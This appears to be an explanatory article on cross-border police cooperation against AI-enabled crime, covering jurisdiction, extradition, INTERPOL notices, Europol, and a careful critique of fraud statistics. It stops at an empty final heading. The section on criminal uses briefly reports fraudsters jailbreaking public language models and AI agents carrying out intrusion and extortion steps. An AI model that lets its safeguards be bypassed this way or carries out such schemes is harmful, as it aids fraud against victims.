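# Cross-border police cooperation against AI-enabled crime

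## What is AI-enabled crime, and why does it need police in several countries?

AI-enabled crime is crime in which an AI system does part of the work, such as imitating a voice, writing to victims or producing code. Much of it happens online, so the offender, the victim, the computers and the money are often in different countries. Police can normally make arrests and search premises only in their own country. Cross-border police cooperation consists of the arrangements for working lawfully within that limit. It includes organisations such as INTERPOL, which connects the police forces of its member countries, and Europol, the European Union's police agency. It also includes treaties on handing over suspects and evidence, and frequent direct contact between officers.

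A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce new text, including computer code. A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.

Criminals use all of these, though not equally. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) reports that fraud networks use generative AI for coding help and call-centre scripts, and increasingly use voice chatbots to screen victims before a human caller takes over. Europol described agents as a still-developing driver of crime. *AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025), a report for British law enforcement, found much the same pattern a year earlier, with AI letting criminal groups automate and expand existing kinds of crime.

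AI-enabled crime crosses borders partly because of how the internet works and partly because criminals plan it that way. Criminal networks outside the EU use generative AI to quickly write messages to EU citizens, with stories tailored to each target. Others rent server space from companies that ignore complaints and court orders as a business practice. Europol found that these companies sometimes lease and sublease their machines through several countries, so an investigator's request reaches a middleman and the data arrive late or incomplete.

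### Old offences, computer offences and rules for developers

The term "AI-enabled crime" describes a method and is not an agreed legal category. *AI crime* (Maras, 2026) sorts these crimes into four groups, the first three taken from the criminologist David Wall. Crimes against the machine are attacks on computers and data. Crimes using the machine include fraud and harassment. Crimes in the machine consist of illegal content, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Maras treats crimes by the machine, which an AI system would commit itself, as something still to come. Countries do not share these categories or a way of counting the crimes, which is one reason nobody knows how large the problem is. Even the older term "cybercrime" has no accepted definition, and *Progress Without Compass* (2026), from the UN's crime and justice research institute (UNICRI), traces how that disagreement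 affects law, policy and police cooperation.

For an investigator, a different division matters more, because it decides which law applies and who the defendant is.

A caller who gets money by pretending to be the victim's grandson commits fraud whether he imitates the voice himself or uses software to do it. Under Article 13 of the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, a person commits fraud by causing someone a loss of property through a deception over a computer system, with the dishonest intention of gaining by it (in the Council of the European Union's 2025 text). The article does not mention AI and does not need to, because the prosecutor must prove the deception, the loss and the intention, but not that the voice was synthetic. Often nobody can be sure whether it was. Maras, for example, writes only that victims "claimed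 to have heard" a relative's voice in cases where investigators suspected a clone. The same reasoning applies to extortion, since a threat to publish an intimate picture unless the victim pays is still a threat for gain if the picture is fabricated.

Other offences target computers themselves. Articles 7 to 10 of the UN convention cover entering a system without right, intercepting private transmissions, damaging or deleting data, and seriously hindering a system's operation. Article 11 covers people who make or sell a program "designed or adapted primarily" for such attacks, if they intend someone to use it that way. That wording seems to exclude a general-purpose language model but arguably covers one that somebody has rebuilt to write malware. The article also protects authorised security testing. Ransomware, which locks or steals a victim's data so that the attackers can demand payment,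 combines an offence against a computer (the intrusion) with extortion (the demand).

All the offences in Articles 7 to 13 require intention, so a prosecutor has to identify a person, or sometimes a company, who intended the act. An AI agent that does most of an intrusion by itself makes that person or company harder to identify, but the prosecutor still has to do so.

Breaking the rules for AI developers is different from AI-enabled crime. Frontier AI rules are legal duties or prohibitions for developers of the most capable AI models, such as a duty to test a model before release or report a serious incident. A developer can break these rules without deceiving anyone or hacking into a computer, and a fraudster can use a model whose developer has complied with every rule in force. Depending on the country, a breach may be a regulatory matter rather than a crime, so cooperation that requires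 a criminal offence may be unavailable.

### Where a state's power stops

Jurisdiction, in the sense that matters here, is a state's lawful power to make rules for people and to hold them to those rules. Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, an entry in a standard encyclopedia of international law, divides it into three:

- Jurisdiction to make law is the power to decide that certain conduct is a crime, and for whom.
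- Jurisdiction to try a case is the power of a state's courts to decide whether somebody broke that law and what should follow.
- Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to impose the consequences by force, and it includes arrest, search and seizure.

A state can make laws that cover conduct abroad and try people for it. A state's most common ground for applying its law is that the offence took place on its territory, but not every part of the offence has to happen there. Oxman gives the example of a person in one country who defrauds residents of a second country into sending money to a third. He writes that territorial jurisdiction may exist both where the offender started the offence and where he carried it out. A state may also apply its law to its own nationals wherever they are. Some states claim the right to try a foreigner who has harmed one of their nationals abroad, which is more controversial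 because nobody can be expected to know the criminal law of every tourist's home country.

The leading judgment is the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the *Lotus*, a French steamer, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas. People aboard the Turkish ship died, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France objected that Turkey had no right to do so. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled for Turkey. It treated the Turkish ship as Turkish territory, and it knew of no rule that forbade a state to try someone for harm in its territory merely because he was elsewhere when he caused it. Lawyers call this principle the effects doctrine.

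The doctrine's limits are still disputed. Oxman points out that the effects in the *Lotus* case were physical, while most later disputes have concerned economic effects, which one act can have in many states at once. He sees the same problem with speech and the spread of information. It is also unsettled whether a state needs a recognised ground to apply its law abroad or may do so unless a rule forbids it. These doubts matter little for an ordinary fraud with an identifiable victim, because the country where the victim was deceived and lost the money has a strong claim to jurisdiction on any of these views.

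The same judgment also held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a custom or treaty allows it. A state can still make a foreign caller's conduct criminal and try him for it, because its parliament and courts do that work at home, but an arrest has to happen where the caller is.

Police may investigate or make arrests in another state only if that state consents, according to the American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), part of a handbook for judges. The handbook treats an operation without consent as an infringement of sovereignty and an unlawful use of force. Oxman extends the prohibition to any governmental act, and Article 5 of the UN convention does not change it.

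Enforcement therefore depends much more on where the person or thing is than on whose law is at stake. Even if a United States court had the right to decide a case, American officials cannot seize the loser's property abroad. A state can also arrest a suspect for another country even though its own criminal law never applied to what he did.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1911 that a state may punish someone who acted outside it and did harm within it, "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power". Most of the practical difficulty in policing AI-enabled crime across borders lies in meeting that condition.

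States have occasionally abducted suspects from other countries to put them on trial. Oxman records that the highest courts of France, Israel and the United States have all held that a trial may go ahead after an abduction, and that their decisions have drawn criticism. The rulings do not make the abduction itself lawful.

### Asking another country for help

A state that cannot act abroad has to ask the other state for help. Extradition is the formal surrender of a person by one state to another, for trial or to serve a sentence. Mutual legal assistance is a formal procedure for asking another state to gather evidence for a criminal case. States use it mainly when someone must be compelled, such as when officers search a house or a bank has to disclose its records. According to the Home Office's *Request for Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2022), the British interior ministry's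 guidelines for foreign authorities, these requests usually come from courts or prosecutors. For this reason, the practice is also called judicial cooperation.

Both procedures may depend on dual criminality, the condition that conduct be a crime in both countries before one helps the other. The test is based on the underlying conduct, and Article 35 of the UN convention makes explicit that the two countries need not name or classify the offence the same way. A cloned-voice fraud should therefore meet the condition easily, whether the local charge is computer fraud or obtaining money by deception. A sexual deepfake of an adult may not meet it, because some countries treat sharing one without consent as a crime and others have no such offence. One government may therefore have grounds to refuse a request that another would routinely grant.

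The convention ordinarily requires dual criminality for extradition, but a state may waive this requirement if its own law permits. A state that receives a request for mutual legal assistance may refuse it for lack of dual criminality, but it may also choose to help anyway.

Police forces in different countries exchange much of their information without a formal request. An officer in one country asks a counterpart in another who is behind a phone number, or whether a name has come up before. The Home Office guidelines say this route is sometimes easier and quicker, and recommend using it to gather enough information to draft a formal request later. It is the only route for tracing criminal assets in the United Kingdom, because formal assistance does not cover tracing.

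Information of this kind helps an investigator decide where to look, but it may be worthless as evidence in court. *Obtaining Assistance from the UK in Asset Recovery* (2013), a guide for foreign partners, states that British prosecutors applying to a court cannot rely on financial intelligence about where assets are and need evidence that identifies them. An investigator may therefore know which account holds the stolen money some time before anyone can prove it.

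Police channels can supply evidence as well as intelligence. According to the Home Office, courts in many legal systems accept material directly from British police as long as the British police agree. The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes in England and Wales, advises its lawyers that investigators can often obtain evidence from overseas through police cooperation, without a prosecutor's help. Whether a document counts as evidence depends on the rules of the court that will hear the case and on the terms set by the country that supplied it. Under Article 40 of the UN convention, for example, a state that receives evidence for one case may not use it in another without the sender's consent, although it may always disclose material that helps the accused.

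### One case in five countries

The following case is invented. An accountant at a firm in country A gets a call from someone who sounds like her finance director and tells her to make an urgent payment to a new supplier. The voice is an AI clone, and she sends the money. The callers are in country B. They route the call through a rented server in country C, where they also keep their files. The payment goes to a bank account in country D and is moved on within hours. The callers made the voice with a commercial AI service whose operator keeps its records in country E.

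Each country controls what is on its own territory:

- A has the victim. Its police can question the accountant, collect the firm's phone and payment records and open a fraud investigation, and its courts have a strong claim to try the callers.
- B has the suspects. Its police can arrest them and search their office, phones and computers.
- C has the server. Its authorities can seize the machine, copy what is on it or disconnect it.
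- D has the bank account. Its authorities can freeze whatever is left and make the bank disclose who opened the account and where the rest of the money went.
- E has the AI company's records, which may show who held the account with the service, how they paid and what they asked it to produce. Its authorities can order the company to hand them over.

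## How much crime uses AI, and how good are the figures?

Nobody knows what share of crime involves AI. Police agencies have good evidence that criminals routinely use it for certain tasks, especially writing messages and impersonating people. The published figures are much weaker than this evidence. Some measure something other than AI, and others are survey results that had been exaggerated by the time they reached headlines.

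Crimes that use AI are hard to count because victims usually cannot tell whether a fluent email or a familiar voice was produced with AI. Police have little reason to find out, since a fraud charge does not depend on it. Many victims never report the crime. Much of the remaining data comes from companies that sell protection against fraud and hacking. These companies often see more attacks than the police do, but they also profit when people are alarmed.

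### What criminals use AI for

Europol bases its April 2026 assessment largely on what police in EU countries reported during 2025. Besides the call-centre scripts and screening chatbots already described, it found fraudsters using generative AI to pose as bank helpdesks or police officers and to make fake emails from company executives more realistic. Sellers on the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software, offer language models without the usual safety restrictions. Yet many criminals simply "jailbreak" public models, meaning that they bypass those restrictions. Europol takes this last point from industry intelligence. It regards this reliance on public models as a weakness for the criminals, presumably because a company that runs a public model can notice misuse and close the account.

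INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (March 2026) describes similar uses worldwide. Criminals fake kidnappings by sending families AI-generated pictures of a relative and demanding a ransom. They combine real and invented personal details to create new identities. They also use fabricated sexual images for sextortion, which is blackmail with intimate pictures. Workers trafficked into scam centres, where criminals hold them and force them to run online fraud, have said they were told to try sextortion if an investment pitch failed.

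The two agencies' agreement is good evidence that these uses are common, although the agencies draw on overlapping police forces and security companies. It cannot show how common they are, because an analyst who collects striking cases from many countries learns little about the ordinary ones.

The agencies differ more on AI agents. INTERPOL writes that agents "can autonomously plan and execute entire fraud schemes". Its footnote gives one example, a 2025 report by the AI company Anthropic. The steps INTERPOL lists, such as breaking into systems and calculating a ransom, look more like extortion by hackers than fraud. A month later, Europol still saw agents as a developing driver. Both can be right, since INTERPOL was describing what the tools can do, while Europol was describing what criminal networks were doing in 2025. Europol forecasts that agents will raise the threat from online fraud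 "to unprecedented levels".

Europol uses the term "velocity gap" for the growing difference in speed between criminals and the police. AI cuts the time criminals need to prepare an attack and lets them run more attacks with less personal involvement. Investigators still have to wait for companies and foreign authorities to reply, and by the time they ask for data, the provider has often deleted it. A fraudster can register a web address and use it before anyone gets it blocked. According to INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), a bank may spot a suspicious transfer but need a court order to freeze the account, and getting one often takes weeks or months.

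The velocity gap is a description, not a measurement. Europol uses it to argue that police need their own AI tools, longer data retention by companies and easier access to the data. Many of the delays it describes come from legal procedure and would exist without AI, though AI probably makes them more harmful.

### What the FBI counted

The best national figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime from the public. Its report on 2025 was the first to count AI separately. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, 22,364 of 1,008,597 complaints (about 2.2 per cent) referred to AI, and they accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in reported losses (about 4.3 per cent).

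For comparison, the FBI's *IC3 brochure* puts losses at $929 million from romance scams and $3 billion from business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate an executive or supplier by email to divert a payment. These categories overlap with the AI count, since a romance scammer may also use AI.

The FBI counted complaints that "contained references to" AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the bureau has said the true figures may be higher. That seems likely, because many victims of AI-written messages would not know that AI was involved.

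The reported losses can also include crimes that didn't use AI. Some victims may blame AI for a deception that a person carried out without it. Others may have lost money to a scheme that advertised AI. INTERPOL's African report describes fraudsters promoting fake AI trading platforms, and a complaint about one of these would mention AI whether or not the fraudsters used any. Such complaints could add considerably to the total, since iTnews reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams. The true figure is probably higher than $893 million, but it could be lower.

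The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that mentioned AI and about $21,000 across all complaints. Investment scams, the costliest category in the FBI's figures, make up about 71 per cent of the AI-related losses but only about 41 per cent of all losses. That difference alone might explain the higher average, so the figures don't show that AI doubles a fraudster's takings.

In one year, more than 22,000 people told the FBI about a crime they thought involved AI. The FBI's count has faults, but it has a clear definition and can be compared with a known total.

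### "More than half of cybercrime in Africa"

In August 2026 INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa". The figure comes from its African report, published in June, and is not based on a count of crimes.

INTERPOL sent a survey covering 2025 to 49 African member countries, and 36 replied. The response rate was 94 per cent in West Africa but only 56 per cent in East Africa. The respondents were police, cybersecurity units and judicial authorities. Asked how often AI was used in the cybercrime cases they had observed, 47 per cent chose "occasionally" and 8 per cent "frequently"; the other options were "rarely", "never" and "not sure". INTERPOL added the two figures and wrote that 55 per cent of cybercrime cases involved AI, but the figure is the share of respondents who reported occasional or frequent use.

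A single case cannot involve AI "occasionally", so the survey answers must describe a country's cases in general. The percentages also match 17 and 3 out of 36, so officials in 20 of 36 countries probably said they saw AI at least occasionally. An official who had seen it in one case out of fifty could honestly have given that answer, so the survey is compatible with AI playing a part in most African cybercrime or in very little of it.

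The respondents were also poorly placed to judge. Only 22 per cent of digital forensic units had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats, and most frontline investigators had no training in recognising AI-generated material. Eighty-nine per cent of respondents said under-reporting was pervasive. INTERPOL compared the answers with data from security companies and other private partners, but a company can detect attacks only on the systems it monitors.

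The report's sextortion figure has a similar problem. INTERPOL says that sextortion surged in 2025, probably because AI can produce realistic fake images, and cites 600,000 detections by the security company TrendAI. But most of those detections were mass emails from a botnet, a network of infected computers under a criminal's control. The emails threatened to release intimate material unless the recipient paid in cryptocurrency. A criminal can send such a threat without having any picture, real or fake, so the 600,000 detections are weak evidence of how much sextortion uses AI.

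INTERPOL also reports that deepfake incidents in Africa increased sevenfold between the second and fourth quarters of 2024, citing Smile ID, a company that sells identity checks. Such a company may well be among the first to notice a real increase, but its count also depends on how many customers it has and how well its software detects fakes.

The survey does support the more modest claim that officials in more than half of the countries that answered believed they were already seeing AI in cybercrime, including in places where police have few specialists and little equipment.

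### Where the $442 billion comes from

INTERPOL's fraud assessment estimates global losses from financial fraud at $442 billion in 2025. The figure covers scams of every kind, with or without AI, and does not show AI's share.

INTERPOL took the number from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a non-profit whose partners include companies and governments. The alliance produced it with Feedzai, a company that sells fraud prevention systems. The alliance's *Global Scams on the Rise* (2025) bases the number on a survey of 46,000 adults in 42 markets, 23 per cent of whom said they had lost money to a scam in the previous 12 months.

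The Global Anti-Scam Alliance published the results on 7 October 2025, so the losses cannot cover all of 2025 and some must date from 2024. UNICRI's *Tracking the unseen* (2026) more accurately dates them to 2024–25. In its policy agenda for 2026, the alliance says the money was lost across the 42 countries surveyed, so the figure is not a worldwide total.

There are good reasons to survey the public and not rely on police records. In the alliance's 2026 survey of 17,460 adults in 13 Asian markets, 71 per cent had encountered a scam but only 4 per cent had reported one to the authorities. The difficulty comes in turning a few hundred answers into a national total. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Measuring What Matters*, which explains a stricter method that the alliance introduced in 2026, works through the example of France:

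- Of 2,410 people surveyed, 129 said they had lost money to a scam.
- Applying that proportion to the adult population gives 2,901,896 victims.
- The average reported loss was €1,573.
- Multiplying the two gives a national loss, which the alliance states as €4.65 billion. (The published numbers actually multiply to €4.56 billion.)

Each of the 129 people therefore stands for about 22,500 French adults. If one of them overstated a loss by €100,000, the national estimate would rise by more than €2 billion. The alliance points out that victims sometimes make this kind of error by confusing the profits a fraudster promised them with the money they paid in. Under the new method, people with larger losses are asked to confirm the amount, and losses above a household's annual income are excluded unless the respondent can explain them. Even if every answer were accurate, chance could move the estimated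 number of French victims by about 17 per cent in either direction.

The alliance's global figures have varied far more than that. Kight and Jagueneau, in *Strengthening the Global Fight Against Fraud and Scams*, cite its estimate that scams cost the world over $1 trillion in 2024. If both estimates were right, losses would have more than halved while INTERPOL and Europol both saw fraud growing. Much of the difference probably comes from how the losses were estimated rather than from a change in the amount of crime.

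According to CGAP's *Fraud in digital finance*, Nasdaq Verafin, which sells software for detecting financial crime, put global fraud losses at $579 billion in 2025 but attributed only $62 billion of that to scams. The alliance's figure for scams is seven times as large. The two organisations probably define scams differently, which readers can't tell from either figure alone.

Between 2024 and 2025, member countries issued 54 per cent more fraud-related notices and diffusions, two kinds of alert or request circulated through INTERPOL. INTERPOL cites this increase in one place as evidence that police are cooperating better and in another as evidence of the scale of fraud. The increase could reflect either or both, so it is not a reliable measure of how much fraud has grown. Losses have not risen everywhere, and INTERPOL notes that Singapore's fell to about $721 million in 2025.

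Scams cost people many billions of dollars a year. The FBI alone received reports of more than $20 billion in online crime losses for 2025, most of it from fraud. The global total is uncertain by several hundred billion dollars, and the share involving AI is unknown.

### Is fraud with AI 4.5 times as profitable?

INTERPOL also states that fraud that uses AI is an estimated 4.5 times more profitable than fraud that doesn't. INTERPOL (2026) repeated this as a key finding in a news release, without naming the source. The estimate comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments and sells its analysis to police and businesses.

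Chainalysis identified which known cryptocurrency scams had paid sellers of AI tools through a blockchain, the public ledger that records cryptocurrency payments. Those scams took in $3.2 million each, against $719,000 for the others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. The figures are for revenue, not profit, and cover only cryptocurrency scams, but INTERPOL applies the comparison to financial fraud in general.

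It also cannot show that AI caused the difference. A large operation has more money for tools and makes more payments that Chainalysis might trace. A gang that uses a free chatbot, or pays for one by card, would be counted in the group without AI. To find out whether AI makes a scam more effective, a researcher would need to try the same deception on two similar groups of people, using AI on only one, and compare how many in each group fell for it.

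The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports, from the same analysis, that operations with links to AI sellers handled 35.1 transfers a day, against 3.89 for the others. They had about nine times as many transfers but only 4.5 times the revenue, so if both groups ran for similar periods, they earned about half as much per transfer. These figures support The Next Web's conclusion that the AI-linked operations reached more people, but not its conclusion that they also persuaded more of them. On this evidence, AI may help criminals mainly by letting them run more scams at once, with no sign that each scam works better.

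## What can INTERPOL and Europol do, and what is left to national police?

If AI mainly lets criminals run more scams at once, police get more leads that point abroad and more requests from foreign colleagues. INTERPOL and Europol exist largely to handle these leads and requests. Their staff pass on information, look for links between cases and help national forces act at the same time. They cannot arrest suspects or search houses, and each national force decides for itself whether to act.

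### INTERPOL's working parts

Each of INTERPOL's 196 member countries has a national central bureau, an office of its own government that connects its police to the organisation. Britain's bureau is part of the National Crime Agency (NCA), and the American one belongs to the Department of Justice. The bureaus use a secure network called I-24/7 to exchange messages and search INTERPOL's databases, which include records of wanted people, fingerprints and stolen passports. Officers without a connection to the network have to go through their bureau to run a check. In *Secretary General Stock Directional statement*, Stock told the 2024 assembly that more than 40 countries had extended the network across their territory since 2014.

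INTERPOL's permanent staff, called the General Secretariat, have their headquarters in Lyon. Security on Screen's *INTERPOL to expand Lyon General Secretariat headquarters following agreement with France* reports that nearly 1,000 officials live in the area. The cybercrime directorate works from INTERPOL's complex in Singapore. Its analysts combine information from police and security companies, write threat assessments and prepare operations involving many national forces.

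Governments control INTERPOL through the General Assembly, which meets once a year and decides by resolution. Between meetings, an Executive Committee supervises the staff. According to INTERPOL, the committee has 13 members: a president, three vice-presidents and nine delegates from the four regions.

INTERPOL's best-known tool is the notice, an alert or request that the General Secretariat sends to all members, usually because one country has asked for it. The colour indicates the purpose:

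- Red asks police to find a wanted person and arrest him pending extradition.
- Blue asks for information about someone's identity, location or activities.
- Green warns about a person who is likely to offend again.
- Yellow concerns missing people, and Black concerns unidentified bodies.
- Orange warns of a serious and imminent danger.
- Purple describes a criminal method or device, such as a new way of using deepfakes.
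- Silver asks for help in tracing assets.

A diffusion is a similar request, except that the country sending it can choose which members receive it.

### One request, from a detective to an arrest abroad

In the invented case of the accountant in country A who paid a caller with a cloned voice, a detective there has a phone number that seems to belong to someone in country B. She asks A's national central bureau to find out who uses it. The bureau may send the request back because it is too vague or the loss is too small. If the bureau forwards it, B's police have to fit it in among their own cases, and they may answer in a day, in several months or never. INTERPOL's constitution calls on members to cooperate as far as their laws allow, but INTERPOL cannot force them to.

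Suppose country B supplies a name. A court in country A issues an arrest warrant, and A can now ask B directly to arrest the man and hand him over. A also requests a Red Notice in case he travels. INTERPOL staff in Lyon check whether the request complies with the organization's rules, and can refuse to publish the notice. For example, the offence must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least two years, and the case must not be political.

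The man then lands in another country, F, and a border officer sees the notice. It is a request, not a warrant, so F's law determines what she may do. Some countries treat a Red Notice as sufficient grounds for a provisional arrest, but police in the United States need an American warrant. If F arrests him, A must send a formal extradition request. F's courts may reject it, and its government may be free to refuse even if the courts approve.

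If he had stayed at home, B might have been unable to extradite him, because many countries do not surrender their own citizens. B could still prosecute him itself if its law allowed. INTERPOL makes only one of these decisions, which is whether to publish the notice.

### Political cases and misused notices

Article 3 of INTERPOL's constitution bars the organisation from any activity of a political, military, religious or racial character. Helping with ordinary fraud cases seldom conflicts with this rule. But a government that wants to pursue a critic abroad can accuse him of fraud or terrorism, and the paperwork may look much like that of a genuine case.

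In November 2018 Thai police detained Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer whom Australia had recognised as a refugee. Bahrain had obtained a Red Notice against him. INTERPOL cancelled the notice within days because its policy on refugees did not allow it. But cancelling a notice does not oblige a country to release someone it has detained, and Thailand held him until the following February.

People who believe INTERPOL unlawfully holds data about them can complain to the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files. The commission is independent of the General Secretariat and can order the Secretariat to correct or delete the data. Its decisions bind INTERPOL but do not remove copies that national police have already saved in their own systems.

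The General Assembly elects the commission's members, and all seven seats were due for election in 2026, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Wrapping Up the 2025 INTERPOL General Assembly in Morocco*. Red Notice Monitor urged governments that care about INTERPOL's constitutional limits to prepare their candidates early. Its editors are lawyers who act for people fighting Red Notices, so they see failures more often than successes. But they are right that it is a weakness for governments that misuse notices to vote on who reviews them.

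Much the same applies to the Executive Committee. Lucas Philippe of France won the presidency in 2025. Red Notice Monitor's *2025 INTERPOL General Assembly Closes With Vital Election Outcome* (2025) identified a Turkish official as his main rival and called Turkey a "prolific INTERPOL abuser".

*INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026) records that the 2025 assembly in Marrakech also changed INTERPOL's data rules and the commission's statute. The assembly adopted a general agreement on INTERPOL's privileges and immunities by 117 votes to 2, with 26 abstentions. Countries that ratify such an agreement would normally give the organisation some protection from lawsuits, and Red Notice Monitor (2025) feared that this would leave INTERPOL with less reason to reform. The commission becomes more important if it gets harder to challenge INTERPOL in national courts.

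INTERPOL can also act against a national bureau. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it stopped the Russian bureau from sending diffusions directly to other countries and began checking them first.

### Chinese money for an anti-fraud operation

INTERPOL's member countries pay annual dues, and nearly all of them pay reliably. Red Notice Monitor gives a collection rate of 97.88 per cent for 2023. The dues fund the core of the organisation, but many operations and training projects depend on extra money from governments and other donors.

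First Light 2026, an operation against fraud in 97 countries and territories, received funding from China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the country's police, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese-Funded Interpol Cybercrime Crackdown Leads to 5,800 Arrests* (2026). The ministry has an ordinary interest in fighting fraud, because scam centres in South-East Asia rob many Chinese victims. But it also pursues people whom the Chinese government regards as political enemies. In 2018, INTERPOL deleted a Red Notice that China had obtained against Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist living in Germany.

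A donor might gain influence over notices or access to information, but it is more likely to shape INTERPOL's priorities by paying for some kinds of operation and not others. Fraud is already a priority for most members, so in this case the ministry may have paid for something they wanted anyway. Funding and hosting international operations also makes a police force look like a trusted partner, whatever it does elsewhere.

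INTERPOL has several safeguards against outside influence. Under Article 38 of its constitution, it can receive gifts and grants only if its Executive Committee accepts or approves them. Article 30 forbids staff to take instructions from any government. The ban on political cases applies regardless of who provides the money, and each country that receives a request still decides under its own law whether to arrest anyone.

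These rules give reasonable protection against a donor who wants a particular person arrested. They do much less to stop a donor from shaping priorities or gaining standing. INTERPOL's *Together Against Crime* (2025) announced the election of Wang Yong of China as a vice-president. He sits on the committee that approves the money, but has only one of its 13 votes. The published totals for First Light, which include 99 notices and diffusions, give no sign of political misuse, but outsiders cannot use them to check who sought whom.

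### The Hong Kong assembly

The 2026 assembly met in Hong Kong from 30 November to 3 December. About 160 countries sent delegates, down from 179 in each of the two previous years. The cost of travel or unease about the venue may have kept some countries away.

On the last day delegates adopted a resolution on AI-enabled cybercrime and terrorism, which INTERPOL (2026) counted among the meeting's key results. The fullest public account comes from China's state news agency, Xinhua. According to 奚 and 肖 (2026), in *香江畔共绘全球安全“同心圆”*, delegates recommended that member countries:

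- cooperate more closely on enforcement, and use INTERPOL's support to build up their technical and organisational capacity;
- share more intelligence;
- work with technology companies and AI developers to detect and combat these crimes.

INTERPOL does not appear to have published the resolution. On the opening day, the assembly's page included only the resolution on the Silver Notice (INTERPOL, 2026). The exact wording matters because the same resolution can instruct INTERPOL's own staff but only encourage governments.

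As Xinhua describes it, the resolution creates no new legal duty for any country. Under Article 9 of INTERPOL's constitution, members must do all they can to carry out the assembly's decisions, as far as their other obligations allow. But the resolution only recommends that they share more, so each government can decide how much is enough, and INTERPOL cannot punish one that does nothing. AI developers are not members, so the resolution cannot bind them. Police who want a company's help must still rely on its goodwill or on a law that compels it to cooperate.

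Legal Daily's *通过多项决议加强合作应对人工智能衍生犯罪* reports that INTERPOL's cybercrime director, Neal Jetton, promised operations aimed specifically at crime that AI makes easier. These operations will probably matter more than the resolution.

A country can use INTERPOL's Silver Notice to ask other countries for information about assets linked to a person's crimes, such as fraud or corruption. INTERPOL's assembly first considered the idea in 2015, and a pilot began in January 2025. INTERPOL (2026) announced that members had voted unanimously to make the notice permanent, adding the first new notice colour in more than 20 years. Before publishing a notice, staff check whether the request contains enough detail to act on and complies with INTERPOL's rules. During the pilot, they also checked it against the pilot's own conditions.

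A Silver Notice does not freeze assets. Once police have found a house or an account, the two countries concerned must arrange the seizure between themselves through formal legal assistance procedures.

By November 2025 INTERPOL had published 133 Silver Notices and 35 diffusions for 39 countries. It knew of about 1,800 replies, including negative ones, and countries had sent others directly to each other. A year later the total had passed 300, covering assets worth $2.5 billion, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (2026), a press release from the Hong Kong government's promotional office. INTERPOL had earlier valued the financial harm in these cases at more than €30 billion, but neither amount is money that victims got back.

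The Silver Notice pilot has probably served large cases more than ordinary fraud victims, since its 300 requests covered $2.5 billion, or about $8 million each on average. Chan Hak-kan, a Hong Kong legislator, told Xinhua that the notice would greatly improve victims' chances of recovering money sent abroad. That seems optimistic for a payment that leaves the first account within hours. INTERPOL's separate channel for urgent requests to stop payments, I-GRIP, suits such cases better. A Silver Notice is more useful later, when criminals have turned the proceeds into property, companies or savings.

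Hong Kong's chief executive, John Lee, said in his closing speech that INTERPOL's channels ensure that a suspect pursued in one jurisdiction "is not out of reach in another". The channels make suspects easier to find, but whether anyone arrests them depends on where they are.

### Europol and Eurojust

Europol, based in The Hague, works for a much smaller group of countries whose laws already bind them to cooperate. Article 88 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows it to collect and analyse information and to coordinate investigations. The same article leaves coercive measures, such as arrests and searches, exclusively to national authorities. Europol must agree any operational action with the countries where it takes place. It can ask a country to open an investigation, and the country can refuse but normally has to give its reasons.

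Europol's main strength is that it can compare cases from different countries. Suppose Spanish police seize a phone from a fraud suspect and German police are looking for the owner of a bank account. Neither force could connect the two cases from its own files, but both send their data to Europol, where an analyst finds the account number in the phone's messages and alerts them.

National forces and Europol exchange such information over a secure messaging system called SIENA. The country that supplies information can restrict how others use it. Since 2013, Europol's European Cybercrime Centre has provided specialist analysis and technical help in cases of hacking, online fraud and child sexual abuse. Investigators from several countries, including some outside the EU, also work there in a standing task force, where they can resolve in conversation questions that might otherwise take weeks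 of letters.

EU countries must answer many of each other's police requests within fixed periods. A 2023 directive gives them eight hours for urgent requests when the information is directly accessible, and seven days for most others. A country may refuse on listed grounds, such as harm to its own investigation. INTERPOL has no comparable power to make its 196 members answer requests by a deadline.

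Eurojust does for prosecutors and judges roughly what Europol does for police. It helps them coordinate their requests and decide which country should prosecute. It also supports joint investigation teams, which authorities in two or more countries set up by written agreement for one case. Members of a team can share evidence directly, without a new request for mutual legal assistance each time. When the team needs a search in one country, that country's officers carry it out under their own law. Europol staff may take part but have no coercive powers.

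A joint team takes work to set up, and countries have to agree that the case deserves it. The effort may well be worthwhile for a gang with hundreds of victims in several EU countries, but probably not for the accountant's single payment, unless an analyst could connect her case to others.

Europol and INTERPOL also work with each other. In May 2026 they agreed on joint priorities for the following year, including cybercrime and financial crime (Riehle, 2026, *Europol and Interpol Agree on Key Joint Operational Priorities*). At the Hong Kong assembly, INTERPOL's members approved an agreement with the EU. According to INTERPOL (2026), it updates the terms for cooperation with Europol, Eurojust and the border agency Frontex, and sets conditions for handling personal data.

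### The plan for a larger Europol

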